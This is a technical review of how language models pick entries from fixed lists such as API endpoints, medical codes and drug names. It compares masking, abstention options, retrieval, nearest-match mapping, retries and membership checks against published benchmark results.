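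The constraint also increased the share of code that did not run. Across all 23 models that could use it, 1,817 calls failed this way. Almost half were unfinished and more than a third crashed. In most of the rest, the software timed out while looking for a permitted token. The researchers' prototype cut generation from about 30 tokens per second to between 6 and 11.

Some models chose the right endpoint less often under the constraint. For Code Llama 70B, the share fell from 59% to 57%, although its fully correct calls rose from 30% to 50%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the constraint accepted only one of several valid ways to write a call and so excluded right answers written in other ways.

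A second test supplied the right endpoint and asked only for the arguments. The constraint raised average correctness from 26% to 57%. Another 15% of calls did not run, and the other 28% ran with permitted arguments but did not match the request. The constraint checks that a project number is a number, but not that it belongs to the project the user named. It also does not enforce rules that the specification states only in prose, such as Google Calendar's limit of 250 entries per page.

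The synthetic tasks cover every endpoint equally, including obscure ones. Maninger and colleagues therefore built a second set of 28 tasks from public code on GitHub, covering 11 services. Models that could write working code got 47% right on average without help, probably because they had seen many similar calls in training. They still invented 29% of the endpoints they used. The constraint again reduced invented endpoints to zero and improved correctness for most models. Six of the 23 models did worse, and the smallest, with half a billion parameters, lost 82% of its correct calls. With only 28 tasks, one call changes a model's score by 3.6 percentage points.

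### Whether to use constraints "unconditionally"

Maninger and colleagues conclude that constrained decoding "can be recommended unconditionally for web API invocation tasks". This is reasonable for the use they have in mind, where a developer reads and tests the code a model suggests. Code that does not run is a minor nuisance there, since an editor can discard it and generate another suggestion.

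The advice is harder to defend for an AI agent that sends each request as soon as it writes it, because nobody can stop a call to the wrong real endpoint. On the synthetic tasks, the constraint reduced visible failures (invented endpoints and code that did not run) from 39% to 19%, but it raised calls to the wrong real endpoint by 14 points. By the formula above, the constraint is worth using only if such a call does less than about 1.4 times as much harm as a visible failure.

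That calculation ignores wrong arguments, which became much less common. If they count as hidden errors too, the total rises only from 48% to 49%, and the constraint does more good than harm unless a hidden error is about 20 times as bad as a visible failure. The right figure for a given system is probably between the results of these two calculations. A wrong argument can send a private message to the wrong Slack channel, or it can just be an unnecessary formatting option. Some of the wrong arguments in the unconstrained calls were also illegal, so a server might have rejected them.

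The constraint is therefore a good default for requests that only read data or that someone will test first. These results don't support using it alone for requests that delete, pay or send something. The documentation column suggests that telling the model what the endpoints do matters at least as much as preventing it from inventing endpoints.

All of the constrained models were open models from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers could not apply the constraint to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Without it, GPT-4o invented 15% of its endpoints, about half the average for the open models. Newer models probably invent even fewer, so a constraint would prevent fewer invented endpoints and shift less probability to wrong ones.

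### Adding "none of these" to the list

The theorem requires that a right answer be permitted. An abstention option such as "none of these" meets that requirement even when the drug or code the model needs is missing from the list. Masking cannot make that option less likely.

However, "none of these" may remain very unlikely. Suppose each answer is a single token, and the model gives 90% of its probability to the right drug, which is not on the list, 9% to a wrong drug that is, and 1% to "none of these". The mask removes the 90% and multiplies the other two by ten, so the output is the wrong drug 90% of the time and "none of these" 10% of the time. The high probability that the mask removed is the only sign that the model's most likely answer is missing from the list.

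The position of the "none of these" option matters too. In an ordinary prefix tree, it is a separate branch from the root, so the model has to choose it before writing anything else. In the hydroxyzine example, a model that has written "hydroxy" can no longer reach it. Designers can avoid this by allowing a cancel token at every position. They can also show the model the candidates before the constraint begins.

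Even then, the model has to recognise that nothing on the list fits. Models in the primary-care benchmark assigned codes to meaningless expressions, which is one reason to doubt that it will. Several experiments have tested this ability directly.

### What models do when the right choice is missing

In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) took multiple-choice mathematics questions with ten options and removed the right one. The model could choose one of the nine wrong answers or reply "ABSTAIN". The prompt set the score at 4 points for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, and told the model to abstain if no choice was correct.

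The researchers first discarded 119 of 1,237 questions because the answer key was wrong or because another right answer might remain on the list after they removed the labelled one. In one question, removing the labelled answer, 1:04, would have left the equivalent ratio 15:60.

All nine models still chose wrong answers, at rates from 9.9% for Gemini 3.0 Flash to 52.2% for GPT-4.1 nano. Not knowing the answer explains only some of these errors. Kim and Jung separately examined the questions that a model had answered correctly all three times when the right choice was available. On those questions, GPT-5 chose a wrong answer 10.2% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 19.4%.

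In one example, GPT-5 mini calculated that an infinite series summed to about 1.582. It chose 1.581 when that was an option. When it wasn't, the model got the same sum but chose 1.618 as the closest option. In another example, it correctly calculated that the answer was 3 and noted that 3 was not among the choices. It then assumed that the intended question was a related problem whose answer is 6, and chose 6. A program that reads only the final answer would miss both substitutions.

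The prompt's instructions about abstaining considerably changed how often six models chose a wrong answer on questions they could reliably solve, as the table shows.

| Model | Scoring rule only | "If you are unsure" | "If none is correct" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 23.5% | 21.5% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 23.4% | 20.8% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 41.1% | 48.2% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 75.7% | 65.0% | 45.5% |
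| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 31.2% | 32.5% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 21.7% | 22.8% | 13.6% |

Telling models that the right answer might be missing helped all of them, while telling them to abstain when unsure helped little and sometimes made things worse. So a designer who adds an abstention option should say in the prompt that the list may be incomplete.

Changing the penalty from one point to half a point or two points moved the rates by at most 1.5 percentage points. But a correct answer earned 4 points, so even with the two-point penalty, guessing was worthwhile whenever the chance of being right was above one in three. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about severe penalties. Kim and Jung do cite another benchmark, RiskEval, in which models often kept answering when high penalties made abstaining the better choice.

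Some models chose wrongly more often when they had less room to reason. When the prompt asked for an answer without an explanation, GPT-4.1 mini's rate of wrong choices on questions it could solve rose from 27.6% to 58.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's rose from 13.6% to 69.5%. GPT-5 mini's rate hardly changed. Constrained decoding creates the same difficulty when it permits only a code from the first token.

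Mathematics is probably a favourable case, because a model can calculate the answer and then check whether it is listed. On 340 questions from a range of subjects, GPT-5 mini chose a wrong answer 42.2% of the time even when it had reliably answered the original question. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in 28 older models. Replacing the right answer with "None of the above" cut scores by 30% to 50%, with some of the smallest losses in mathematics and some of the largest in business ethics. The paper suggests that in subjects like business ethics models have to weigh the options against each other, which makes it harder to reject all of them. Choosing a diagnosis code from a doctor's notes is more like answering a business ethics question than a mathematics one.

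### The cost of abstaining too often

A model that always abstains would never choose a wrong entry, so a high abstention rate does not show that a model has noticed when the right answer is missing. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice by giving eight recent ones the same 194 questions with and without the right answer among the options. The questions came from research papers about the Arctic, and "I abstain from answering" was always an option.

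| Model | Abstained, right answer listed | Abstained, right answer missing |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% |

Models abstained only 5 percentage points more often on average when the right answer was removed, and the increase was statistically significant only for ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The differences between models were far larger. When no right answer was available, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra chose a wrong one 98.5% of the time. ChatGPT Astra did so only 25.9% of the time, but it also declined to answer most of the questions that had a right answer.

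An abstention from such a model is therefore weak evidence that the right entry is missing from the list. If the right entry were missing in 10% of all cases and ChatGPT Astra behaved as it did here, the entry would be missing in about 12% of the cases where the model abstained. A hospital that sent every abstention to a person would mostly be paying for reviews of cases where the list contained the right code.

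The small increase may reflect the models' knowledge more than how they used the option. A model that lacks knowledge of a finding about Arctic ecology cannot detect that the finding is missing, and Wilcox and colleagues did not separate out the questions each model could answer. They also used language models to generate and check the questions, without expert review, so some of the "wrong" answers may be defensible.

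The wording of the option for "no listed answer is right" affects how often a model chooses it. Tam and colleagues found that a small Llama model answered 32.3% of questions correctly when the right choice read "None of the above" but only 13.4% when it read "Answer not found".

They also trained a small Llama model on examples with missing answers. Training on pairs of good and bad answers raised its accuracy from 28.5% to 57.7% when "None of the above" was right, but lowered it from 64.1% to 54.7% when the right answer was listed and "None of the above" was a wrong choice. At those rates, the training raises overall accuracy only if the list lacks the right answer in more than about 24% of cases.

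## Retrieving candidates and mapping text to the nearest entry

A real list can have tens of thousands of entries, far more than the few options in a multiple-choice question. Most systems therefore search the list for entries that resemble the text, then have the model choose among them, a design called *retrieve-then-select*. The search can miss the right entry, so the model may have only wrong entries to choose from even when the full list contains the right one.

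### Why systems do not show the model everything

*Generalizable Approaches For Term Normalization* (Berkowitz, 2024) compared four ways of matching medical phrases to SNOMED CT on two datasets, of 106 and 750 terms.

| Method | 106 terms | 750 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 4.6% | 0.9% |
| Model with the whole list in the prompt | 86.4% | 40.8% |
| Closest entry by meaning, no model choice | 86.0% | 76.2% |
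| Search, then model choice | 89.8% | 80.0% |

Accuracy fell by more than half when the prompt contained the longer list, even though the right term was always included. Newer models handle long prompts better, but giving GPT-5 the entire German procedure catalogue still did not increase the number of surgical reports it coded correctly.

Token use is the other obstacle. In the primary-care benchmark described below, 200 search results took up about 4,000 tokens. At that rate, a list of 74,260 ICD-10 codes would need about 1.5 million tokens for every phrase in a medical record.

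### How the search produces a shortlist

The search usually relies on *embeddings*. An embedding is a long series of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system works as follows:

1. The software computes and stores an embedding for every phrase in its index.
2. When a new phrase arrives, it computes an embedding for that too.
3. It compares the new embedding with the stored ones, typically by cosine similarity. For embeddings a and b, this is a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common.
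4. It puts the k most similar phrases and their codes in the prompt.
5. The model picks one code or, if the prompt allows it, none.

An index often holds many phrases for each code, so ten results can include far fewer than ten different codes. In one sample from the benchmark, the results for "dor coluna" (Portuguese for spine pain) included only three.

If r is the chance that the search puts the right entry on the shortlist and s is the chance that the model then picks it, the system is right with probability r × s. A longer shortlist raises r but can lower s. The F1 score of the smallest DeepSeek model in the benchmark fell from 0.51 with 10 results to 0.13 with 100, while the best models' scores changed little.

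Designers can also apply a mask that permits only the retrieved codes, but the model then cannot give the right code if the search missed it.

### The primary-care benchmark

*Large language models as medical code selectors* tested the selection step with ICPC-2, a classification of about 1,300 codes for general practice. The researchers used 437 expressions that people had typed into a Brazilian search engine for these codes. Reviewers with coding experience had marked the acceptable codes for each one. The search covered 73,563 phrases, and 33 models each chose one code from the results. The researchers instructed the models to return an empty answer if no result was good enough.

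GPT-4.5 preview had the highest F1 score, 0.874 with 100 search results, followed by o3 at 0.873. GPT-4o scored only 0.427 without any search results. Taking the first search result, without a language model choosing, scored 0.804, so most of the benefit came from the search.

F1 hides an important difference between these methods. The benchmark counted an empty answer as a miss only if an acceptable code was among the results. The number of each kind of answer follows from the precision and recall figures in an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues, 2025). Precision is the share of a model's chosen codes that were acceptable. Recall here is the number of acceptable choices divided by the total of acceptable choices and misses. The table shows the results when the models had ten candidates.

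| Method | Acceptable code | Wrong code | No usable code | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First search result | 294 | 143 | 0 | 0.804 |
| GPT-4o | 254 | 57 | 126 | 0.765 |
| o3 | 326 | 75 | 36 | 0.869 |

Compared with taking the first search result, o3 added 32 acceptable codes and nearly halved the number of wrong ones. GPT-4o had the lowest F1 score of the three but produced the fewest wrong codes, because it often selected no code. GPT-4o is a better choice than the first search result if a wrong code does more than about 1.5 times as much harm as a missing one, and a better choice than o3 if a wrong code does more than five times as much harm.

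### Where the wrong codes came from

For 16% of the expressions, the top ten results contained no acceptable code. Extending the list to 200 results lowered this only to 13%. Poor search probably doesn't explain all of the remaining failures, since some expressions, such as "inguinal" (of the groin) on its own, were too vague to have a correct code.

The paper divides the wrong choices into three groups:

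| What happened | Share of wrong choices |
|---|---|
| An acceptable code was in the results, but the model picked another | 49% |
| The expression was too vague for any code, but the model picked one | 35% |
| An acceptable code existed, but the search had not found it | 16% |

The paper gives these percentages in a discussion of answers from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and does not specify whether they also cover the other models. They are consistent with another result in the paper, where restricting the test to cases in which the search had succeeded raised F1 by at most about four points. Better search would therefore prevent only a minority of the errors.

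Many of the wrong picks came more from missing context than from the list. ICPC-2 has separate codes for chest pain that seems to come from the heart, the muscles or the lungs, and another for chest pain of unknown origin. A model that receives only the words "chest pain" lacks the information that a doctor who has seen the patient would use to choose between them. The benchmark accepted any of several codes in such cases, but a patient's record should contain the one that fits.

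The index can also lead the model to a wrong code. For "cerebral venous thrombosis", a blood clot in the veins of the brain, the reviewers accepted the codes for stroke and for cerebrovascular disease. But the index linked a nearly identical phrase to "other neurological infection", and DeepSeek-R1 chose that code because of the similar wording. A membership check would miss this error because the infection code is on the list.

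The vague expressions are a practical version of the experiments with no valid option. In the most extreme case, someone typed only the letter "m". The search still returned candidates, including diabetes (through its abbreviation, DM), gout and mania. DeepSeek-R1 described the query as ambiguous several times, then chose mania because the word starts with m. The prompt included instructions to select the best match and to return nothing if no result was good enough, and the model followed the first.

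The researchers ran each model only once, on a small sample of 437 expressions, and found mistakes in the benchmark's answer key. For "drug use", for example, the key accepted only one of two codes that seemed reasonable. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may choose better codes, but they would still lack the patient's notes.

Asking about each candidate separately can make it easier for a model to reject all of them. Dobbins (2025), in *Generalizable and scalable multistage biomedical concept normalization leveraging large language models*, tested this on 1,000 mentions of diseases in research abstracts. Vicuna, a small open model, did better when it reasoned step by step and then answered a yes-or-no question about each candidate than when it chose from all of them at once. But this method requires a separate prompt for every candidate.

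Dobbins also tested a rule that always kept the search engine's first candidate, even if the model had rejected it. This found more of the right entries but also added wrong ones. Dobbins considers that a good tradeoff for research, because someone looking for patients with heart failure can ignore codes for other conditions. The wrong codes would be a problem in billing, where every code on a claim may affect the payment.

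### Replacing text with the closest entry

A simpler design skips the model's choice and replaces the text with the closest entry. In the primary-care benchmark, taking the first search result gave a wrong code for 143 of the 437 expressions. In Dobbins's tests, embeddings alone scored 40.0% on a measure that gives extra weight to recall, compared with 65.6% for the best combination of search and language model.

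Closeness can also mean similar spelling. A common measure is *edit distance*, the smallest number of letters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. It works well for typing errors. "Benzonate", one of the misspellings in the medication data discussed below, is two letters short of benzonatate, a cough medicine.

In either version, the software returns

ŷ = the entry y on the list for which d(x, y) is smallest

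where x is the text and d is the distance. Every list with at least one entry has a closest entry, so the formula always gives an answer. It ranks the entries against each other without testing whether any of them is close enough, and the output looks the same whether the distance was 0 or 15.

In the earlier example, the hospital list lacks hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, and a mask could turn it into hydroxychloroquine. Hydroxychloroquine is eight edits away from hydroxyzine, but hydralazine, which treats high blood pressure, is only three. If both are on the list and nothing else is closer, software that matches by edit distance will replace the antihistamine with the blood pressure drug. Matching by embedding might instead select another antihistamine, which is less alarming but still the wrong medicine. All three substitutions are silent and pass a membership check.

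Matching by spelling works even less well for codes. The incomplete code M54.5 is one edit away from M54.50, M54.51 and M54.59, so the software has to break the tie by a rule unrelated to the patient, such as taking whichever comes first.

### What a distance threshold gains and loses

The obvious remedy is a threshold, so that the software returns nothing when the closest entry is too far away. For edit distance, a limit of two would allow "benzonate" to match benzonatate and prevent hydroxyzine from matching hydralazine. But it would also reject "sulfamet", a shortened name from the same medication data. If that stands for the antibiotic sulfamethoxazole, it is eight letters short. A limit of eight would accept it, but would also allow hydroxyzine to match hydralazine or hydroxychloroquine.

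No single distance threshold handles all of these names correctly, because distance depends on how people write a drug's name as well as which drug they mean. Abbreviations and brand names can be far from the right entry, while unrelated drugs can have similar names. Embeddings help with synonyms, but codes with important differences can still have nearly identical descriptions. A strict threshold mainly removes text that resembles nothing on the list and does little to prevent matches to a wrong entry that closely resembles the text.

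*Automatic genetic phenotype normalization from dysmorphology physical examinations* (Weissenbacher, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that shows the trade-off with real clinical notes. Teams had to match doctors' descriptions of children's physical features to a list of 16,948 terms used in genetics. For 55% of the abnormal findings in the test set, the doctors' wording matched no official term or synonym, so a system that accepted only exact matches would have missed them.

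A team from Dalian University of Technology used a classifier that gave each match a probability, and discarded matches below a cut-off. On the validation data, a cut-off of 0.8 found more of the right terms than 0.95 and generally gave a better F1 score, but the matches it accepted were less accurate. Yet the team's best entry on the final test used 0.95, with a precision of 83% and a recall of 71%. That entry also had more training data, so the cut-off may not explain its result, but the difference is still a reason to recheck a threshold on new data.

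The winning team had GPT-4 mark the relevant words in the note and suggest an official term for them. The software looked for an exact match to the marked words, ignoring word endings, and tried GPT-4's suggestion only if that failed. If neither matched, it returned nothing rather than the closest term. GPT-4 could still suggest a real but wrong term. The system reached a precision of 84% and a recall of 80%, and its F1 score of 0.82 was close to the 0.844 agreement between human annotators.

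### How RxMap uses agreement between two methods

The tool RxMap (Korpela, Rubin and colleagues, 2026) maps the drug names in surveys and medical records to RxNorm entries, relying on agreement instead of a distance threshold. It first uses RxNorm's own approximate search, which breaks names into pieces and divides the number of shared pieces by the number of distinct pieces across both names. If the pieces are words, "sodium chloride" and "potassium chloride" share one of three, for a score of one third.

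A language model then reads the original text and lists the active ingredients. RxMap compares the two results and assigns a confidence label:

- **High:** both methods give exactly the same ingredients.
- **Moderate:** the ingredients match once the software has converted both sets to standard RxNorm names. For example, "acetylsalicylic acid" and "aspirin" are the same drug.
- **Low:** the results still differ, so the software uses only the language model's list. It looks for an RxNorm entry that covers as many of the ingredients as possible, then repeats the search for those left over.

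The last procedure, subset matching, suits products that RxNorm represents with more than one entry. For example, the contraceptive Loestrin Fe corresponds to one entry for its two hormones and another for its iron supplement.

RxMap with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash reached an F1 of 0.966 on 22,624 different medication names from a US health survey, compared with 0.859 for the approximate search alone. Precision, the share of assigned entries that were correct, rose from 0.865 to 0.969. On a second dataset of 1,363 names, F1 rose from 0.896 to 0.956. The language model helped most with misspellings, shortened names and brand names. Each name took about 3.7 seconds and cost about $0.0002.

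Korpela and colleagues describe the tool as robust to the choice of language model, which seems too generous. With GPT-5 nano, F1 on the survey data was 0.906 and 8.9% of the assigned entries were wrong, nearly three times the rate with Gemini. Both versions did better than the approximate search, but the difference between them would be noticeable in a hospital.

The scores also cover only ingredients. RxMap reduces "Naproxen 250 MG Oral Tablet" to naproxen, so an error in the strength or dose form would not affect them. Ingredient-level scoring is enough for a study of which drugs people take, but not for filling a prescription.

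Most of RxMap's errors came from subset matches, which it labels low-confidence. Some entries were too general, such as vitamin D instead of cholecalciferol, a specific form of it. Others gave the active compound of a herbal supplement instead of the plant, or the wrong salt of a branded drug. Users can filter for these results and correct them, which makes the label more useful than a distance score that doesn't distinguish a harmless misspelling from a different drug.

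Agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, though, because the two methods are not independent. RxMap includes the approximate search's answer in the language model's prompt, with an instruction to rely on the original text if the two conflict. If the model still adopts a wrong suggestion, the two results match exactly and the error is labeled high-confidence. A user who reviews only the low-confidence results would miss it. Agreement would be more informative if the model interpreted each name before it received the search result, but the model would then lose a hint that may sometimes help.

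## Checking the list after generation, and what to do when the check fails

RxMap searches RxNorm for similar names, so it can return an entry even for a name that is not on the list. A membership check looks for an exact match. If there is none, the output is unusable, and the system can discard it, try again, repair it or pass the case to a person.

### From the model's answer to a verdict

A membership check has four steps:

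1. The software extracts the entry from the model's answer.
2. It normalises the entry, which means converting it to the form the list uses. For example, "m54.50 " becomes "M54.50".
3. It looks up the result in a specific edition of the list.
4. It returns "present", "absent" or "unknown".

Extracting a code from a model's output can be difficult, but a check that skips this step can wrongly report a valid code as absent from the list. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026), models often added notes or programming-style comments to a field meant only for a diagnosis code. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, tested nine OpenAI and Anthropic models on questions that required answers in JSON. The software rejected 1,126 of 3,997 attempts. In 681 of these, the model had put its answer inside code-block marks. Removing the marks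 made 327 of those answers acceptable, but the other 354 had further faults that did not appear in the first error message.

Only eight of the failures in Verma were mainly due to a value outside a fixed set of choices. The sets were short and the prompt contained them, so the low count fits the earlier finding that supplying the list prevents most nonexistent entries.

Normalisation should remove only differences that have no meaning on the list. Deleting a space from a code is safe, but deleting its last digit changes the diagnosis. A lookup that accepts approximate matches can also change the meaning. The World Health Organization's lookup service for ICD-11, the newest version of its disease classification, has a standard search and a "flexible" one that finds the closest code even when part of the text matches nothing (*MedReaMM*, 2026). *MedReaMM*, a test of diagnostic ability, uses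 the flexible search as a fallback to score answers. In a membership check, that fallback could replace an entry that isn't on the list with a different one that is.

A format check cannot replace the lookup, since one model produced Z99.999W, which looks like an ICD-10 code but does not exist.

The result "unknown" covers cases such as a lookup service that does not respond. Treating it as "absent" rejects valid codes, while treating it as "present" accepts nonexistent ones. *AGDECODE* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem when a logic program cannot decide whether a piece of program code is safe. The tool can either reject the program code or accept it provisionally and check again later. Provisional acceptance is reasonable for a billing code if the second check happens before the claim goes out.

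Khati, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Deterministic AST Analysis*, built a check of this kind for Python functions. Their software loads the libraries that a program uses, lists the functions they contain and looks up each of the program's function calls in that list. On 200 short programs written by GPT-5, it found 141 of the 161 with errors and raised no false alarms on the other 39. Checking all 200 took less than 0.2 seconds.

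One error the tool missed was "plt.plotx", a function that does not exist. Checking against a complete list would have caught it, so the tool probably failed to extract the call correctly or to build a complete list. The researchers chose the faulty programs to contain the kinds of error the tool targets, so it may find a smaller share of the errors in ordinary code.

### Discarding codes that fail

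The simplest response to a failed check is to drop the entry. *Hybrid-Code v2* (Yu, 2025) does this for ICD-10 codes. Its software takes candidate codes for a hospital note from a medical language model and a table of clinical terms, then discards any code that fails one of five checks. The first is a lookup in the official code book. The others check the content, such as whether the note rules the condition out. If a note reads "No evidence of pulmonary embolism", the software should discard the code for pulmonary embolism even though it is on the list.

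Yu reports that the system assigned no nonexistent codes on 5,000 notes. Its precision was 88%, so 12% of the assigned codes were valid but wrong. It found 82% of the codes in the answer key.

The zero follows from the design, since any system that discards every unlisted code will output no nonexistent ones. The other figures deserve little trust. Yu reports that 90% of GPT-4's codes were correct and 18% were nonexistent, which adds up to 108%. Yu also reports that turning off the check for ruled-out conditions raised nonexistent codes from zero to 8%, although the code-book lookup should still have stopped all of them. The abstract gives the system's precision as 92%, not 88%. The answer key is weak too, because Yu converted it from the older ICD-9 codes, and only about a quarter of the official conversions are exact.

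Discarding never adds a wrong code, but it leaves a gap. A person can fill the gap if the software reports it. Otherwise, the insurer receives a claim that is missing a diagnosis.

### Retrying until an entry passes

Retrying means running the model again until an output passes the check. If the prompt stays the same and the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, this is the rejection sampling described earlier.

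Let p(y) be the probability that the model writes a particular listed entry y, and v the probability that it writes any listed entry. The loop can end in y on the first attempt, or on the second after one failure, and so on. The total probability is

p(y) + (1 − v)p(y) + (1 − v)²p(y) + … = p(y)/v

The average number of attempts is 1/v, as *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) also states. When v is 0.42, these formulas give the 86% for drug B and the average of 2.4 attempts in the two-drug example.

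Retrying multiplies the probability of every listed entry by 1/v, including the wrong ones. In the example, the model's most likely output was a drug that isn't on the list. If the patient does take that drug, every retry that passes the check returns the wrong medicine.

The first attempt may well have contained the right name, and a system that keeps only the final output discards it. The system should therefore record the first failed output and the number of attempts, and it should limit the attempts. With a limit of three, 20% of cases in the example would still have no listed entry (0.58³), and the system could pass them to a person.

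Strong models seldom need a retry, though the rate also depends on the task. *UnpredictaBench* (2026), which tests whether models can produce properly random outputs, reports how often calls had to be repeated. On one group of tasks, the rate was 68.6% for Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, and 0.0% for GPT-5.4. On text and code tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 needed a repeat in 10.9% of calls.

### Giving the model information about the failure

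Many systems always pick the most probable token, so repeating the same prompt produces the same failure. Developers can add randomness or tell the model what went wrong. Telling the model what went wrong changes the prompt and therefore the probabilities, so the formula p(y)/v no longer describes the result.

When a check fails and the model is asked to try again, the message has to say specifically what was wrong. *Less Is More* (2026) describes a mobile word game in which the model often repeated a rejected word until the developers listed the rejected words in the prompt. In an experiment reported in *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a model had to correct a punctuation error in formal rules it had written. It succeeded on the first request in 5 of 10 runs when the message was "expected ';'", and in all 10 when the message named the fix. The paper advises stopping after a fixed number of attempts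 or when the same error message comes back. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) found that going from four calls to eight brought no improvement when the model received only raw error messages.

*FOL-Proof* (2026) measured how much the information matters on a harder task, translating sentences into formal logic. It allowed up to three repair attempts for each of 500 translations that its checker had rejected.

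| Information in the retry | Passed the check |
|---|---|
| None | 4.8% |
| Short description of the fault | 22.8% |
| Permitted readings closest to the rejected one | 62.6% |

The model was given the acceptable answers, so the last result is less impressive than it looks. This method is close to replacing text with the nearest entry on a list, except that the model makes the final choice. The pass rate does not measure whether the model chose the meaning that the sentence's author intended.

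Verma gives an example of how a retry can make a model's answer less faithful. The rules required identifiers to begin with a letter, and a model used "888_7th_avenue" as the identifier for an address. Many identifiers would satisfy the rule, such as "building_888_7th_avenue", but the task doesn't determine which one is right. With up to three retries per step, 948 of 973 runs ended with valid output at every step. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed all 475 of its first attempts, but retries eventually led to valid output in 451 of those cases. Verma did not measure whether the contents were correct.

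*An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL* (Rao, Swarnakar and Syed, 2026) measured correctness for a system that turns questions about Chicago crime records into database queries. Before running a query, the system has the database plan it, which fails if the query names a column that does not exist. The model then receives the error message and has up to two more attempts. The retries got all 160 failed queries to run.

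With the most detailed prompt, the system produced a working query for 88 of 96 questions. A filter had wrongly rejected the other eight before the model wrote anything. The system answered about 84 of the 96 questions (87.5%) correctly, so some working queries gave wrong answers. A simpler system without the filter or the retries answered 91.5% correctly. Because Rao and colleagues added the filter and the retries together, their results do not show how often a retried query was right.

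### Repairing the entry with software

Software can also repair a failed entry without running the model again. Khati and colleagues' tool replaces an unknown function with the known function whose name is closest by edit distance. It also makes other repairs, such as adding a missing import, and in total it fixed 124 of the 141 faulty programs it had detected.

The remaining 17 include silent substitutions. In one case, the tool changed the misspelled "np.arrya" to "np.array", which creates a list of numbers, although the task required "np.mean", which averages them. The new name passes the membership check, and the change removed the misspelling, which was the only visible sign of an error.

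Repair can also break correct outputs. *Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors* (2025) compared several ways of repairing database queries. One method changed only queries that were probably wrong, fixing 78 and breaking 4. The others fixed 147 on average but broke 51. They still produced more correct queries overall, but they are the worse choice if breaking a correct query does more than about 1.5 times as much harm as fixing a wrong one does good. If the list is complete, a membership check avoids most of this damage because it triggers a repair only when the output cannot be correct.

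### Masking and retrying compared

Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, compared masking with retrying on 1,034 questions that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had to turn into database queries. Retrying until a query followed the grammar took 2.06 attempts on average and gave the right result for only 57.6% of questions. Masking took one attempt but gave the right result for 52.5%, which is consistent with masking distorting the model's preferences among valid outputs.

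A faster method from the same paper gives the same probabilities as retrying. After each attempt, the software records the invalid continuations along the path the model took and subtracts their probability from later attempts. Suppose the first attempt in the two-drug example produces the unlisted drug. The software then reduces the weight of A's opening from 0.6 to 0.06, because only a tenth of the probability behind that opening leads to a listed name. The next attempt succeeds 91% of the time instead of 42%, and the six-to-one ratio of B to A stays the same. On the database questions, this method was right 57.8% of the time with 1.11 attempts on average. *AdapTrack* (2025) uses a related idea for calls to software libraries, returning to an earlier token when the mask has removed most of what was likely to follow.

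Retrying does worse when valid outputs are rare. *BriConstrain* (2026) tested models that write instructions for toy-brick assemblies, in which no two bricks may occupy the same space. In one test, constraining generation produced about twice as many collision-free builds as allowing up to eight attempts per brick. Constrained generation took 1.56 times as long per token as unconstrained generation, while retrying took 2.47 times as long.

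In *Cross-Dialect Generalization Without Retraining*, Rath (2026) found a similar advantage for masking in MLIR, a family of languages that compilers use internally. Each language, or dialect, has a machine-readable list of its operations and the data each one accepts. A small model, SmolLM2, wrote programs under a mask built from these lists. Three models with roughly 9 to 20 times as many parameters wrote without a mask, and the software retried when a program broke the grammar. Every system also had to retry when a program used an undefined value, and each had a limit of five retries. The table shows the share of programs that MLIR's standard checker then accepted.

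| System | Arithmetic and functions | Linear algebra |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B, mask | 53.2% | 80.0% |
| StarCoder2 15B, retries | 66.8% | 54.9% |
| CodeLlama 34B, retries | 59.8% | 58.7% |
| Granite Code 34B, retries | 51.5% | 35.7% |

The mask put the small model well ahead in linear algebra but not in arithmetic. On a third dialect, the larger models scored almost perfectly on 200 template-based tasks, while SmolLM2 scored 61.5%.

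Comparing different models reveals little about the methods, so Rath also ran SmolLM2 on the arithmetic tasks without the mask. The checker accepted 20.0% of its programs with neither the mask nor retries, 24.5% with retries alone, and 52.0% with the mask. If every attempt at every task had an independent 20% chance of passing, five attempts would produce a valid program for 67% of the tasks, but retries added only 4.5 percentage points. Part of the reason is that the retry loop did not run the full checker, so it kept some programs that the checker later rejected. The small gain also suggests that the model kept failing on the same tasks.

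An accepted program can still compute the wrong function. Rath ran SmolLM2's accepted programs on random inputs and compared the results with those of reference programs. In arithmetic, 43 of 68 programs computed the right function (63.2%), but in linear algebra only 8 of 22 did (36.4%).

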